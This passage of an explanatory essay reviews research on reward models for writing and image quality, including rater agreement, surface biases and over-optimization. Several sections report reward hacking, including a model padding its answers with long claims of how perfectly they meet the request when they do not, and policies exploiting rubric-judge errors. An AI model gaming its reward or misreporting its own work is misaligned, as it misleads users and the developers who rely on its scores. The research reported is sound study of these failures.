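The Russian émigré artists Vitaly Komar and Alex Melamid tried to make paintings that satisfied average taste. Independent Curators International's *The People's Choice* describes how they hired a polling firm in 1994 to ask Americans roughly 100 questions, including which colours, sizes, brushstrokes and subjects they liked in a painting. The artists used the answers to paint *The Most Wanted* and *The Most Unwanted*, and later did the same for other countries. According to Image Object Text's *What would you choose?* (2012), the poll reached 1,001 Americans, and the most wanted painting was a mostly blue and green landscape about the size of a dishwasher, with a group of people and George Washington. Of those polled, 49% preferred scenery with lakes, rivers or oceans, so about half would have chosen something else.

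Komar and Melamid combined features that were popular separately, whereas a Borda count would have ranked whole paintings. Nobody had asked for the combination. A rubric that adds up points for separate virtues has the same weakness. The painter Gwenn Seemel says the paintings followed everyone's taste yet inspire few people individually, but also suspects the artists of draining them of spirit to make their point. Because the paintings are satire, their blandness is poor evidence that averages must be bland.

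In an exchange kept by the digital art organization Rhizome, the artists wrote that they had expected Americans to have diverse tastes and that the results of their poll contradicted this. A visitor to their site objected that the poll left no room for views its designers had not already formulated. The same objection applies when raters must choose between two outputs, because a rater who dislikes both cannot say so.

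### What a good match would look like

Whether 70% accuracy is good or poor for a reward model depends on how much the raters agree with one another. Let a be the probability that two raters make the same choice. The best possible single score then matches an individual rater's choice with a probability somewhere between a and

(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The upper limit applies if raters split in the same ratio on every pair of outputs, and the lower limit applies if they agree completely on some pairs and split evenly on the rest.

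The general readers studied by Chakrabarty and colleagues had an agreement score of 0.08 for writing quality, meaning two of them agreed on roughly 55% of pairs. A single score could match such a reader on at most about 66% of pairs, which is its ceiling. Motwani and colleagues had three annotators compare stories from their trained model with stories from the model it started as, and two annotators agreed 77% to 85% of the time. At 81% agreement, the ceiling is between 81% and 89%. The ceiling for photographs, about 72%, is between those for the two writing studies.

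Agreement on literary judgements also depends on the question. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects results from earlier studies. In one, experts gave stories a pass or fail on matters such as pacing, character and setting, and their agreement scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.39. By contrast, agreement was about 0.7 among experts who classified unreliable narrators.

The accuracy ceiling rises when the correct answer comes from many people, and rises further when researchers discard close contests. Both are true of LitBench, the test by Fein and colleagues, so a perfect predictor of the Reddit forum's taste might score well above their best model's 78%. The storytelling judge built by Li and colleagues matched professional screenwriters on 68.3% of pairs. That is nearly as good as a second screenwriter would do if two screenwriters agree about 70% of the time, but much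 worse if they agree 90% of the time.

### How accurate the scores are

Li and colleagues started with over 4,000 pairs of stories labelled by screenwriters. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis and a verdict for each pair, and they kept about 1,400 pairs on which its verdict matched the screenwriter's whichever story was shown first. They trained a smaller model to imitate these analyses, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct verdicts. Some of the pairs in this second stage had labels on which several language models agreed, so the smaller model partly learned their shared taste. The second stage raised its accuracy from 63.1% to 68.3%, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. The test had 500 pairs and a margin of error of about four points.

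It is unclear how much the written analysis helps. Fein and colleagues found that adding reasoning to a judge lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), ByteDance Seed and M-A-P tested models on 1,800 pairs of texts in English or Chinese, after screening out grammatical errors, factual mistakes and large differences in length. Ordinary reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy and prompted judges 53.9%. One reasoning reward model reached 81.8% in English, but two others scored between 50% and 63% across the two languages.

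The researchers conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect errors. That is plausible, but their annotators first trained for eight hours on a common rubric, and a pair counted only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the winner. The labels therefore partly reflect a taught standard, which an untrained judge had no chance to learn.

For comparison, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, tested whether reward models could tell how many of a request's stated requirements a text met. They generated texts from the full request and from versions with one or more requirements removed, so they knew the correct ranking. Their reward model's rankings correlated with it at 94.6 out of 100, and human rankings at 95.7. A reward model can therefore judge writing nearly as well as people when the standard is explicit.

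### Learning from experts' edits

Some researchers have tried to get a clearer signal by having experts edit a text instead of choosing between two. A choice between two weak paragraphs reveals little about good writing, and the paragraphs may differ in many ways. An edited paragraph keeps the content of the original and differs only where the expert saw a problem.

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited to remove clichés, ornate prose and needless exposition. They treated each edited version as better than the original, and both versions also had a quality score from 1 to 10. They trained reward models on 1,000 of these pairs and tested them on the Writing Quality Benchmark, which combines 4,729 judgements from five sources.

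The table gives the percentage of choices that each model matched. It also includes Fein and colleagues' model, which learned from Reddit votes.

| Source of pairs | Trained on experts' edits | Trained on Reddit votes | AI-text detector | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror: human and AI texts, judged by experts | 99.8 | 50.2 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 67.7 |
| Art or Artifice: longer stories, judged by experts | 80.6 | 47.2 | 72.6 | 56.2 | 85.4 |
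| LAMP: AI drafts and edited versions, judged by experts | 72.6 | 47.8 | 56.5 | 37.8 | 41.4 |
| Style Mimic: two human texts, judged by experts | 67.3 | 66.8 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| LM Arena: two AI texts, judged by the public | 51.0 | 53.8 | 48.4 | 55.4 | 59.6 |

The model trained on experts' edits averaged 74.3% over the five sources, compared with 64.3% for o3 and 40.9% for GPT-4o. Skywork, a general reward model that scores 93% on a standard test, reached 60.5%. The language models are old now, and current ones may do much better.

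The average score overstates how well the model trained on edits judges writing. A tool that only detects AI text scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror, so the human text must have been the preferred one in every pair, and a model could do well there by recognizing AI text. Without that source, the model's lead over o3 shrinks from ten points to about four. On Style Mimic, the only source that compares two human texts, the model did no better than o3.

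The last row shows how much a model's predictions depend on whose choices it was trained on. The model trained on experts' choices predicted the public's choices no better than chance. Fein and colleagues' model, trained on one public's choices, was close to chance on another public's choices and on three of the four expert sources.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu also tested their score on new text. Nine professional writers, working without any model's help, ranked a first draft, a randomly chosen revision and the highest-scoring of up to 20 revisions. The highest-scoring revision had the best average rank, at 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. The writers agreed with the score on 66% of pairs overall. Small differences in score are weak evidence of a difference in quality, since an individual writer agreed with the score only 55% of the time when two scores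 differed by half a point or less, compared with about 80% when they differed by more than three points.

Fein and colleagues' test on new stories had a weaker result. They generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and had 46 crowd-workers compare the stories that their model ranked best and worst. The workers chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. This may be because the workers disagreed with one another, because the stories were too similar, or because a score learned from Reddit doesn't transfer to AI stories. Xia and colleagues also report that their reward model had trouble finding the best of several strong, similar AI stories, which are the kind a policy produces in training.

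### Surface cues

When people disagree about the important qualities of a text, a small preference that they share can dominate the score. Suppose half of all readers choose ornate prose over plain prose 80% of the time, and the other half choose plain prose equally often. These strong tastes cancel, and ornateness gets a score of zero. If everyone also slightly prefers longer texts, choosing them 55% of the time, length gets a score of 0.2. With β = 0.1, a policy that wrote the longer version half the time before training would then write it 88% of the time.

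Length is the best-documented cue of this kind. Before Fein and colleagues balanced their data, the longer story won in 65% of pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds bulleted lists, unnecessary jargon and vague statements that touch on many points. *BiasReducer* (2026) also tests for emojis, exclamation marks, hedging and agreement with the user. Raters may also favour familiar wording, a tendency called typicality bias. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), lay judges often said they chose a text because it flowed well or was easier to follow. These are real merits, but a text can have them even if it has little substance.

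Removing a cue from the score is hard because the cue often carries some information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which two corrections for length reduced overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on requests where people wanted the longer answer. It mainly warns that a policy prevented from exploiting one cue may exploit correlated ones instead.

Some reward models also favour the style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a policy may receive inflated rewards if its reward model comes from the same family and prefers that family's phrasing. An AI judge can show a similar preference. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a Qwen judge rated them 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of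 winning. The judge agreed moderately well with experts about whether a review covered the expected papers, so they disagreed mainly about the quality of the synthesis.

### Whose taste an image score contains

The LAION aesthetic predictor scores images for beauty, and it helped select training images for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of LAION, a non-profit that publishes data for training AI, built the predictor alone. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where its standards came from. About 60% of its training images came from an English-language photography contest site. Another 34% were AI-generated images rated by 294 enthusiasts, of whom the 50 most active supplied 87% of the ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining images. Schuhmann explained in a video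 that he had weighted the three collections according to his "subjective taste".

Taylor and colleagues then scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. In a second collection, mostly of modern Western painting, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic Paris street scenes, reached the threshold. Only one of 762 Picassos and none of 4,968 abstract paintings did.

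The researchers see an imperial and male gaze in these results, partly because images whose captions mention women were more likely to pass. The museum data more strongly support a narrower conclusion, that the predictor scores photographs of objects low. It also passed only one of 37,709 European sculptures and decorative objects and none of 30,011 Greek and Roman works, so low scores for objects may explain much of the gap between cultures. Even so, a filter that rejects objects will remove most of the art of some cultures.

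The Borda result doesn't apply to the predictor, which learns ratings rather than comparisons, but the predictor still fails to identify divisive work. The photography dataset includes the full distribution of votes for each picture, and pictures with widely spread votes tended to be unconventional. But the predictor was trained on the averages, which hide the difference between a picture that everyone finds fairly good and one that some people love and others hate.

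Audits can also mistake one preference for another. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in pictures of faces and recorded how the ratings from four image scorers changed. On 54 AI-generated images, the LAION predictor seemed to strongly favour darker skin. On 210 real photographs, the effect was 6.5 times smaller and in the opposite direction. Two of the scorers, LAION and PickScore, mainly penalized any departure from the original photograph. This pattern was not clear in the other two.

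This doesn't show that image scorers are free of racial bias, since changing the lightness of skin is not the same as changing a person's apparent race. Xu describes a larger audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues, which found that two scorers, HPS and ImageReward, ranked White subjects highest. After optimization against these scorers, more than 80% of Black subjects were reclassified as White.

### Whether the average is the right target

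A company with hundreds of millions of users might accept all this and still want the average. If someone asks for a poem without indicating their taste, and poem D is worth 6 to everyone, writing D is better than picking one of the three favourites at random, which is worth 3.3 to the reader on average. Strength of feeling is also hard to compare between people, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

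But a score fitted to comparisons isn't the average, and the company can't use it to find out whether D is worth 6 or 3. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training on their choices removes the information, which slightly improves the service for the majority and seriously harms the few who need the grant. Keeping the information would have given users a higher average benefit.

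The case for the average also assumes that everyone must get the same poem. A chatbot answers each person separately, and if it could learn which poem each reader loves, the average value would be 10 whatever D was worth. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* attributes inaccurate rewards and poor results for subgroups to averaging over different preferences, and personalized rewards are one proposed remedy. Xu cites an argument that image reward models penalize deliberately ugly pictures even when the user has asked for them.

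The average seems a reasonable target where people mostly want the same thing and a bad result does harm, as with the wording of a bank's error messages. It is a poor target for poems and paintings, because a reader can quickly skip a poem they dislike but will rarely find one they love if the model has almost stopped writing that kind.

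## How prose and pictures change when they are optimized for a quality score

A score that predicts readers' choices between existing stories fairly well can still be a poor training target. Training produces stories unlike any the raters saw, and it favours the ones the score overrates. As a result, the output often changes in a recognizable way, for example by overusing a particular word or repeating the same composition.

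### The over-optimization curve

Finding out when a rising score stops meaning better text would require people to judge new outputs at every stage of training, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with six billion parameters as the judge. They treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the true quality of an answer, and had it pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models on these choices, optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller models' scores (the proxy scores), and recorded the gold score throughout.

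They optimized in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n answers, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. The KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary output is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 3.2 for n = 64, the number of stories Fein and colleagues generated per prompt, and only about 10 for n = 60,000.

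If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these formulas:

R = d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n sampling

R = d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning

Roughly, α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how soon it stops rising. Both are constants fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.

The proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to the distance d, while the gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell. Under the formula for best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up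 to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reward hacking begins before the gold score peaks, as soon as the proxy score rises faster than the gold score. After the peak, further training makes the answers worse. A developer who watches only the proxy score won't notice either change.

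### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random errors in the score can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer two points above average on the proxy is then, on average, one point above average on the gold score. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average. Gao and colleagues make this argument and conclude that the errors in their experiment must have had a different distribution or a different cause.

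The survey by Wang and colleagues gives the usual explanation, which is that strong optimization moves the policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data. The score then depends mostly on surface features that accompanied quality there. For example, a reward model may have been trained on stories in which the better one was often somewhat longer, but never on a story that was five times too long.

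Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. They assume that the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. Even if they identify the best of these, the best of n draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 log n) above the average.

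If K is smaller than the logarithm, the policy stays too close to the reference model to use everything in the data. Additional movement beyond the logarithm can't improve the answers and may follow the score's errors. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful K by only about 0.7.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns. Under the square-root rule, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%.

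The pattern held when the gold model's labels were sampled randomly using the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed about a third of them. Inconsistent raters therefore don't prevent a reward model from being useful, although more data would not average out a bias that most raters share.

The curve also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula that describes the curve in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimization and may have made it worse. In all three of these studies a model judged true quality, so strictly speaking they show how one model's judgement differs from another's.

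### Creature words in OpenAI's models

The curve treats quality as a single number, but optimizing for a score can also change a model's style while hardly affecting the quality of any one answer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After that model's launch in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. OpenAI was investigating complaints about an overfamiliar tone, and it counted these words only because a safety researcher had noticed a few of them and asked for the check.

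The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time its distribution gave a clue to the cause. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the one called "Nerdy" came with an instruction to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere.

The instruction alone could explain some of this. To look for a cause in the training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

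This percentage is a share of datasets and doesn't measure the size of the advantage, but even a small advantage can make a rare feature common over several rounds of training. Suppose one output in a thousand mentions a goblin, and such outputs earn 0.2 points more than others. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the ideally trained policy mentions goblins in 0.7% of its outputs. If that policy becomes the reference model for another round with the same reward, the share rises to about 5%, and after a third round to 29%.

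OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. But during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs with and without the instruction. The same weights produce both kinds of output, and reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a habit rewarded in one condition will stay there.

The outputs then became training data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples. Developers often use a model's own outputs this way. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

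OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered examples containing them out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress the habit in that model. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after the personality was retired. This confirms that the personality's instruction mattered, but it doesn't test the effect of the reward or the reused data, since the model had already been trained. OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward, so its account of the cause is based on correlations, though the parallel rise during training is fairly strong evidence.

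The case involves both reward hacking and drift. A reward for a personality favoured particular words, and their use grew over several releases although nobody had chosen this. OpenAI does not say whether other metaphors became rarer, so it is unclear whether the outputs also became less varied. It does say that a single "little goblin" could be charming. Repetition made the joke annoying, and a reward that scores one answer at a time cannot penalize a joke for appearing in thousands of other answers.

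### Padding and self-praise

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Qwen3-32B, mostly on Chinese writing tasks, with an ordinary reward model that gives each text a single score. Such training often teaches a model to end its response with a long explanation of how perfectly the text meets the request, even when it doesn't. Here, these explanations had a mean length of 417 in responses with a mean length of 1,872, more than a fifth of the total.

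Their alternative, Writing-Zero, reduced the explanations to a mean of 58 in responses of 1,292. A model trained only to imitate examples was in between, with explanations of 125 in responses of 1,251.

Writing-Zero's reward comes from a judge that reads two texts written for the same request. The judge writes down the principles that matter for that request, criticizes both texts and scores each from 0 to 10. As in the storytelling system by Li and colleagues, a text earns +1 if it beats one picked at random from its group and −1 if it doesn't. One possible reason this discourages padding is that winning by a wide margin earns no more than barely winning, so there is less to gain from exaggerating whatever the judge likes.

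The judge was worse than the ordinary reward model at predicting human choices, with 57.5% accuracy on creative writing compared with 64.7%. A score's accuracy at ranking a fixed set of texts is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a policy is trained on that score.

The model trained with the ordinary reward eventually produced largely unreadable text. It still scored 8.87 on the public benchmark WritingBench, the highest result in the comparison, while Writing-Zero scored 8.29. On Jia and colleagues' own test, the unreadable model scored 2.83 and Writing-Zero scored 3.84. That test uses another reward model, which they say agrees closely with human judgement.

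Jia and colleagues changed the training algorithm when they began judging texts in pairs, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the pairwise judging. The advantage on their test was also much smaller when training started from a model that had already learned from examples (0.24 points instead of 1.01). Human evaluators compared the two models from this second experiment on 166 requests and preferred the one trained with the pairwise judge 28 times and the other 18 times, with 120 ties. Chance could easily produce that difference. The pairwise method may be most useful for preventing a collapse, which is less likely when the starting model already writes well.

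### Answers that satisfy the rubric and get worse

A rubric replaces the overall score with separate criteria, which should make it harder to earn points with padding. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested this on medical and scientific questions. Its design separates errors in how the judge applies the rubric from important omissions in the rubric itself.

To study the judge's mistakes, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured how much of the credit on criteria the policy had just begun to satisfy, according to the training judge, was rejected by all three panel models.

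With the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Judges often gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, or credited a claim that the answer only hinted at. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as often.

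Using a stronger judge did not solve the problem with the rubrics. A panel of three models compared medical answers from the untrained model with answers from the model trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. The same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so the reversal must come from the rubrics.

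When the trained model's answers were judged without rubrics on seven-point scales, they gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. Overall quality fell by 1.02 points.

The researchers suggest that the decline came from an imbalance in the rubrics. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could be misleading or long-winded. During training, the answers went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to meeting 42.5%, but met a slightly smaller share of the others. They also grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether a more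 balanced rubric would have prevented the decline.

They did not study creative writing, but a typical rubric for fiction has a similar imbalance. If it rewards sensory detail, distinct voices and a surprising ending, a story can get full marks by cramming in all three and still be tiresome to read.

The verdicts made without rubrics also came from language models, so it would be useful to know whether doctors agree with them. But language-model judges tend to favour longer answers, and that bias would probably have helped the trained model.

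In ordinary training, several of a judge's biases can operate at once, so it is hard to tell when the policy starts to exploit any of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add known biases to a judge. This lets them identify when the hacking starts and compare how easily a policy discovers each bias.

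### Pictures with higher aesthetic scores

Image generators can lose quality in two ways that an aesthetic score doesn't measure. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, call them semantic collapse, in which the pictures no longer show recognizable content, and diversity collapse, in which they become too similar to one another. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to score well on the LAION aesthetic predictor. Methods that directly follow the score's gradient (the direction of change that raises it fastest) reached high scores, but the pictures matched their prompts much less closely and varied much less.

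*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the same generator and predictor. In the table, they measure variety with LPIPS, an estimate of how different two images look, and the match to the prompt with ImageReward, a reward model trained on people's preferences.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Variety | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
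| No training | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO (reinforcement learning) | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TDPO (reinforcement learning) | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DRaFT (follows the score's gradient) | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV (Lee and colleagues' method) | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with a KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS (search without training) | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

Every method that changed the model's weights reduced variety. The evidence about prompts is weaker because the results varied a lot. For DDPO, the standard deviation was 1.01, larger than the drop. But the figures for DDPO and DRaFT come from the last checkpoint before over-optimization began, so longer training would presumably have done more harm.

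These losses depend on the optimization method as well as the score. DAS, which searches for high-scoring pictures and leaves the model unchanged, reached the same aesthetic score as DRaFT but lost no variety, and its pictures matched their prompts slightly better than before. DAV uses a similar search to find varied, high-scoring pictures and then trains the model to imitate them. It reached the highest aesthetic score of the trained models and lost less variety than the older methods.

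In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) report that image generators trained on human-preference scores settled into recurring styles, colours and templates that the reward model scored highly. Which styles emerge presumably depends on the scorer's preferences, such as the LAION predictor's bias against abstract art. Optimization can also change a picture's content, as in the audit that Xu describes, where it changed the apparent race of people.

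Liang and colleagues found that hacking was usually worse when the reward was an automatic check. They used GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the objects named in the prompt, arranged correctly. Their generator learned to draw the objects correctly and leave the background simple or empty. GenEval's results for these pictures were correct, but it measures only part of what makes a picture good, and the rest got worse during training.

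Developers commonly try to prevent this with a KL penalty. Liang and colleagues found that the penalty slowed the rise in reward, but that pictures from runs with and without it showed similar faults at similar rewards. They compared the pictures only by eye. Similarly, Gao and colleagues had found that, for text, the penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given KL divergence, so its effect resembled stopping the training early. They warned that this might depend on their settings.

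In theory, a strong enough KL penalty does more than delay the failure, because it keeps the policy close to the reference model however long training lasts. But the policy then gains less reward, and the same faults can appear if the developer weakens the penalty to gain more. In the table, the penalty gave DAV more variety and a better match to the prompt but a lower aesthetic score. This is consistent with the same trade-off, because the final scores do not show how DAV's pictures looked when their aesthetic score first passed 6.99.

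Liang and colleagues got better results by adding a human-preference score to GenEval as a second reward, which brought back the backgrounds and made the compositions look more natural. The shortcuts could still take over with enough training, so the researchers also recommend early stopping. One generator scored lower on GenEval when trained on three rewards together (0.924) than when trained on GenEval alone (0.976).

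### How much error training tolerates

Imperfect judges can still train good models. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, using rubrics and a choice of twelve judges. Three frontier models then graded the results. Training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge produced, on average, 95% of the improvement from the best judge in each comparison. Grading with Gemma cost an estimated 98.8% less than grading with the frontier models.

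As in Writing-Zero, judges that were more accurate on fixed outputs did not always train better policies. On one set of medical questions, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the frontier models more closely than Grok 4.20 did (0.81 against 0.71 on a measure where 1 is perfect), but the policy it trained scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for Grok's.

Part of the reason may be that the training algorithm, GRPO, compares answers to the same prompt. If a judge scores them all too high by the same amount, their order stays the same and the error has no effect. Random errors also tend to cancel over many updates. Plesner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on programming tasks in which random errors in up to 20% of the rewards lowered performance by only about one point. An error that consistently favours one feature, such as length, does not cancel, and a policy can learn to exploit it.

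Very poor judges made policies worse. With LFM2 24B as the judge, whose verdicts agreed with the frontier models only about half the time, the smallest policy ended up below its untrained score, and its answers shrank from an average of 808 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about one. But policies of all three sizes also fell below their untrained scores when the judge was Qwen3 8B, which agreed moderately well with the frontier models, so agreement did not predict every failure. For one of these policies, the judge was a copy of the starting model. That arrangement has its own problems, but they cannot explain the other two failures.

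Even in the successful runs, answers to the legal and financial questions grew from averages of about 1,900 and 2,400 tokens to about 4,900, just under the limit of 5,000. By the end, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of the answers, depending on the run. This happened with every judge used for those questions, in training without an effective KL penalty. Plesner and colleagues did not test for reward hacking and can't say whether the added text was useful. But an answer that stops mid-sentence is clearly defective, and the scores evidently did not penalize this enough to stop the growth.

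The frontier models also graded the trained policies with the same kind of rubric that had supplied the rewards. The study therefore shows that a cheap judge can often apply a rubric in place of an expensive one, but not that a higher rubric score means a better answer. In the rubric-hacking study, the medical model trained under the strong judge won easily when the panel used the rubrics and lost only when the panel graded without them.

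The length of training may matter too. Plesner and colleagues evaluated their policies after 50 or 100 steps. In the rubric-hacking study, the policy trained with the weak judge improved on a separate medical benchmark until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Steps in the two studies may not be equivalent, but researchers who stop training early can miss this kind of decline.

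## Clarity as a reward, and how it differs from taste

A reward model can learn clarity from readers' choices, as it can taste, but readers are more likely to be wrong about clarity. Someone can hardly be mistaken about enjoying a poem, but they may find a medical leaflet clear and still have misunderstood it. Developers can therefore test clarity as well as ask readers to rate it. They can time people as they read, ask questions about the content, or check whether readers notice a mistake. Ratings and tests sometimes favour different texts.

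### Rated and tested clarity

In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 150 crowd workers without medical training read plain-language summaries of 50 biomedical abstracts. People wrote some of the summaries, and GPT-4 wrote the others. The workers rated the two kinds about equally for simplicity and coherence, but answered more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human summaries.

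A rating one standard deviation higher still went with about four percentage points more correct answers, so readers who got lost seem to have partly noticed. But this link is too weak to guarantee that readers better understand the kind of text they rate higher on average.

Even this link did not appear in *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of 50 lay readers. Each person read three expert-written summaries of medical research and three that GPT-5.2 had tailored to questions the person had just asked a chatbot. The tailored summaries had better ratings on all nine scales and a higher average comprehension score (9.83 instead of 9.03), but across readers the correlation between ratings and comprehension was never stronger than 0.08. Fifty people are too few to rule out a modest correlation, and talking to the chatbot may itself have helped them understand.

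The largest of these experiments is Google's *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). It used Gemini 1.5, now an old model, to simplify 31 difficult passages on six subjects, and randomly assigned 4,563 people to read the originals, the simplified versions or both. When people could see the text while answering, readers of the originals got 44.3% of the questions right and readers of the simplified versions got 48.2%.

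Accuracy rose by 14.6 points for biomedical articles and by between 3.5 and 5.5 points for finance, technology and law. Since the six groups of readers were nearly equal in size, these figures imply that accuracy on the other two subjects, biology and literature, fell by about two points on average, which may be chance. Yet readers of the simplified passages in these two subjects were significantly more confident in their answers. A reward based on confidence would therefore have favoured simplification in both, while one based on correct answers probably would not.

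### Features of hard-to-read AI prose

By 2026 many users were complaining that the newest models were hard to understand. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for an explanation in the models' grammar. They studied nine frontier or near-frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5) and five small open models from the Llama and Olmo families. All 14 wrote persuasive essays for seven school assignments, and 12 held long chats with a simulated user on ten everyday topics. The nine larger models also fixed bugs in five software projects and explained their changes.

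In this text the researchers counted features that earlier experiments had linked to difficulty in reading. The examples come from the models' own output.

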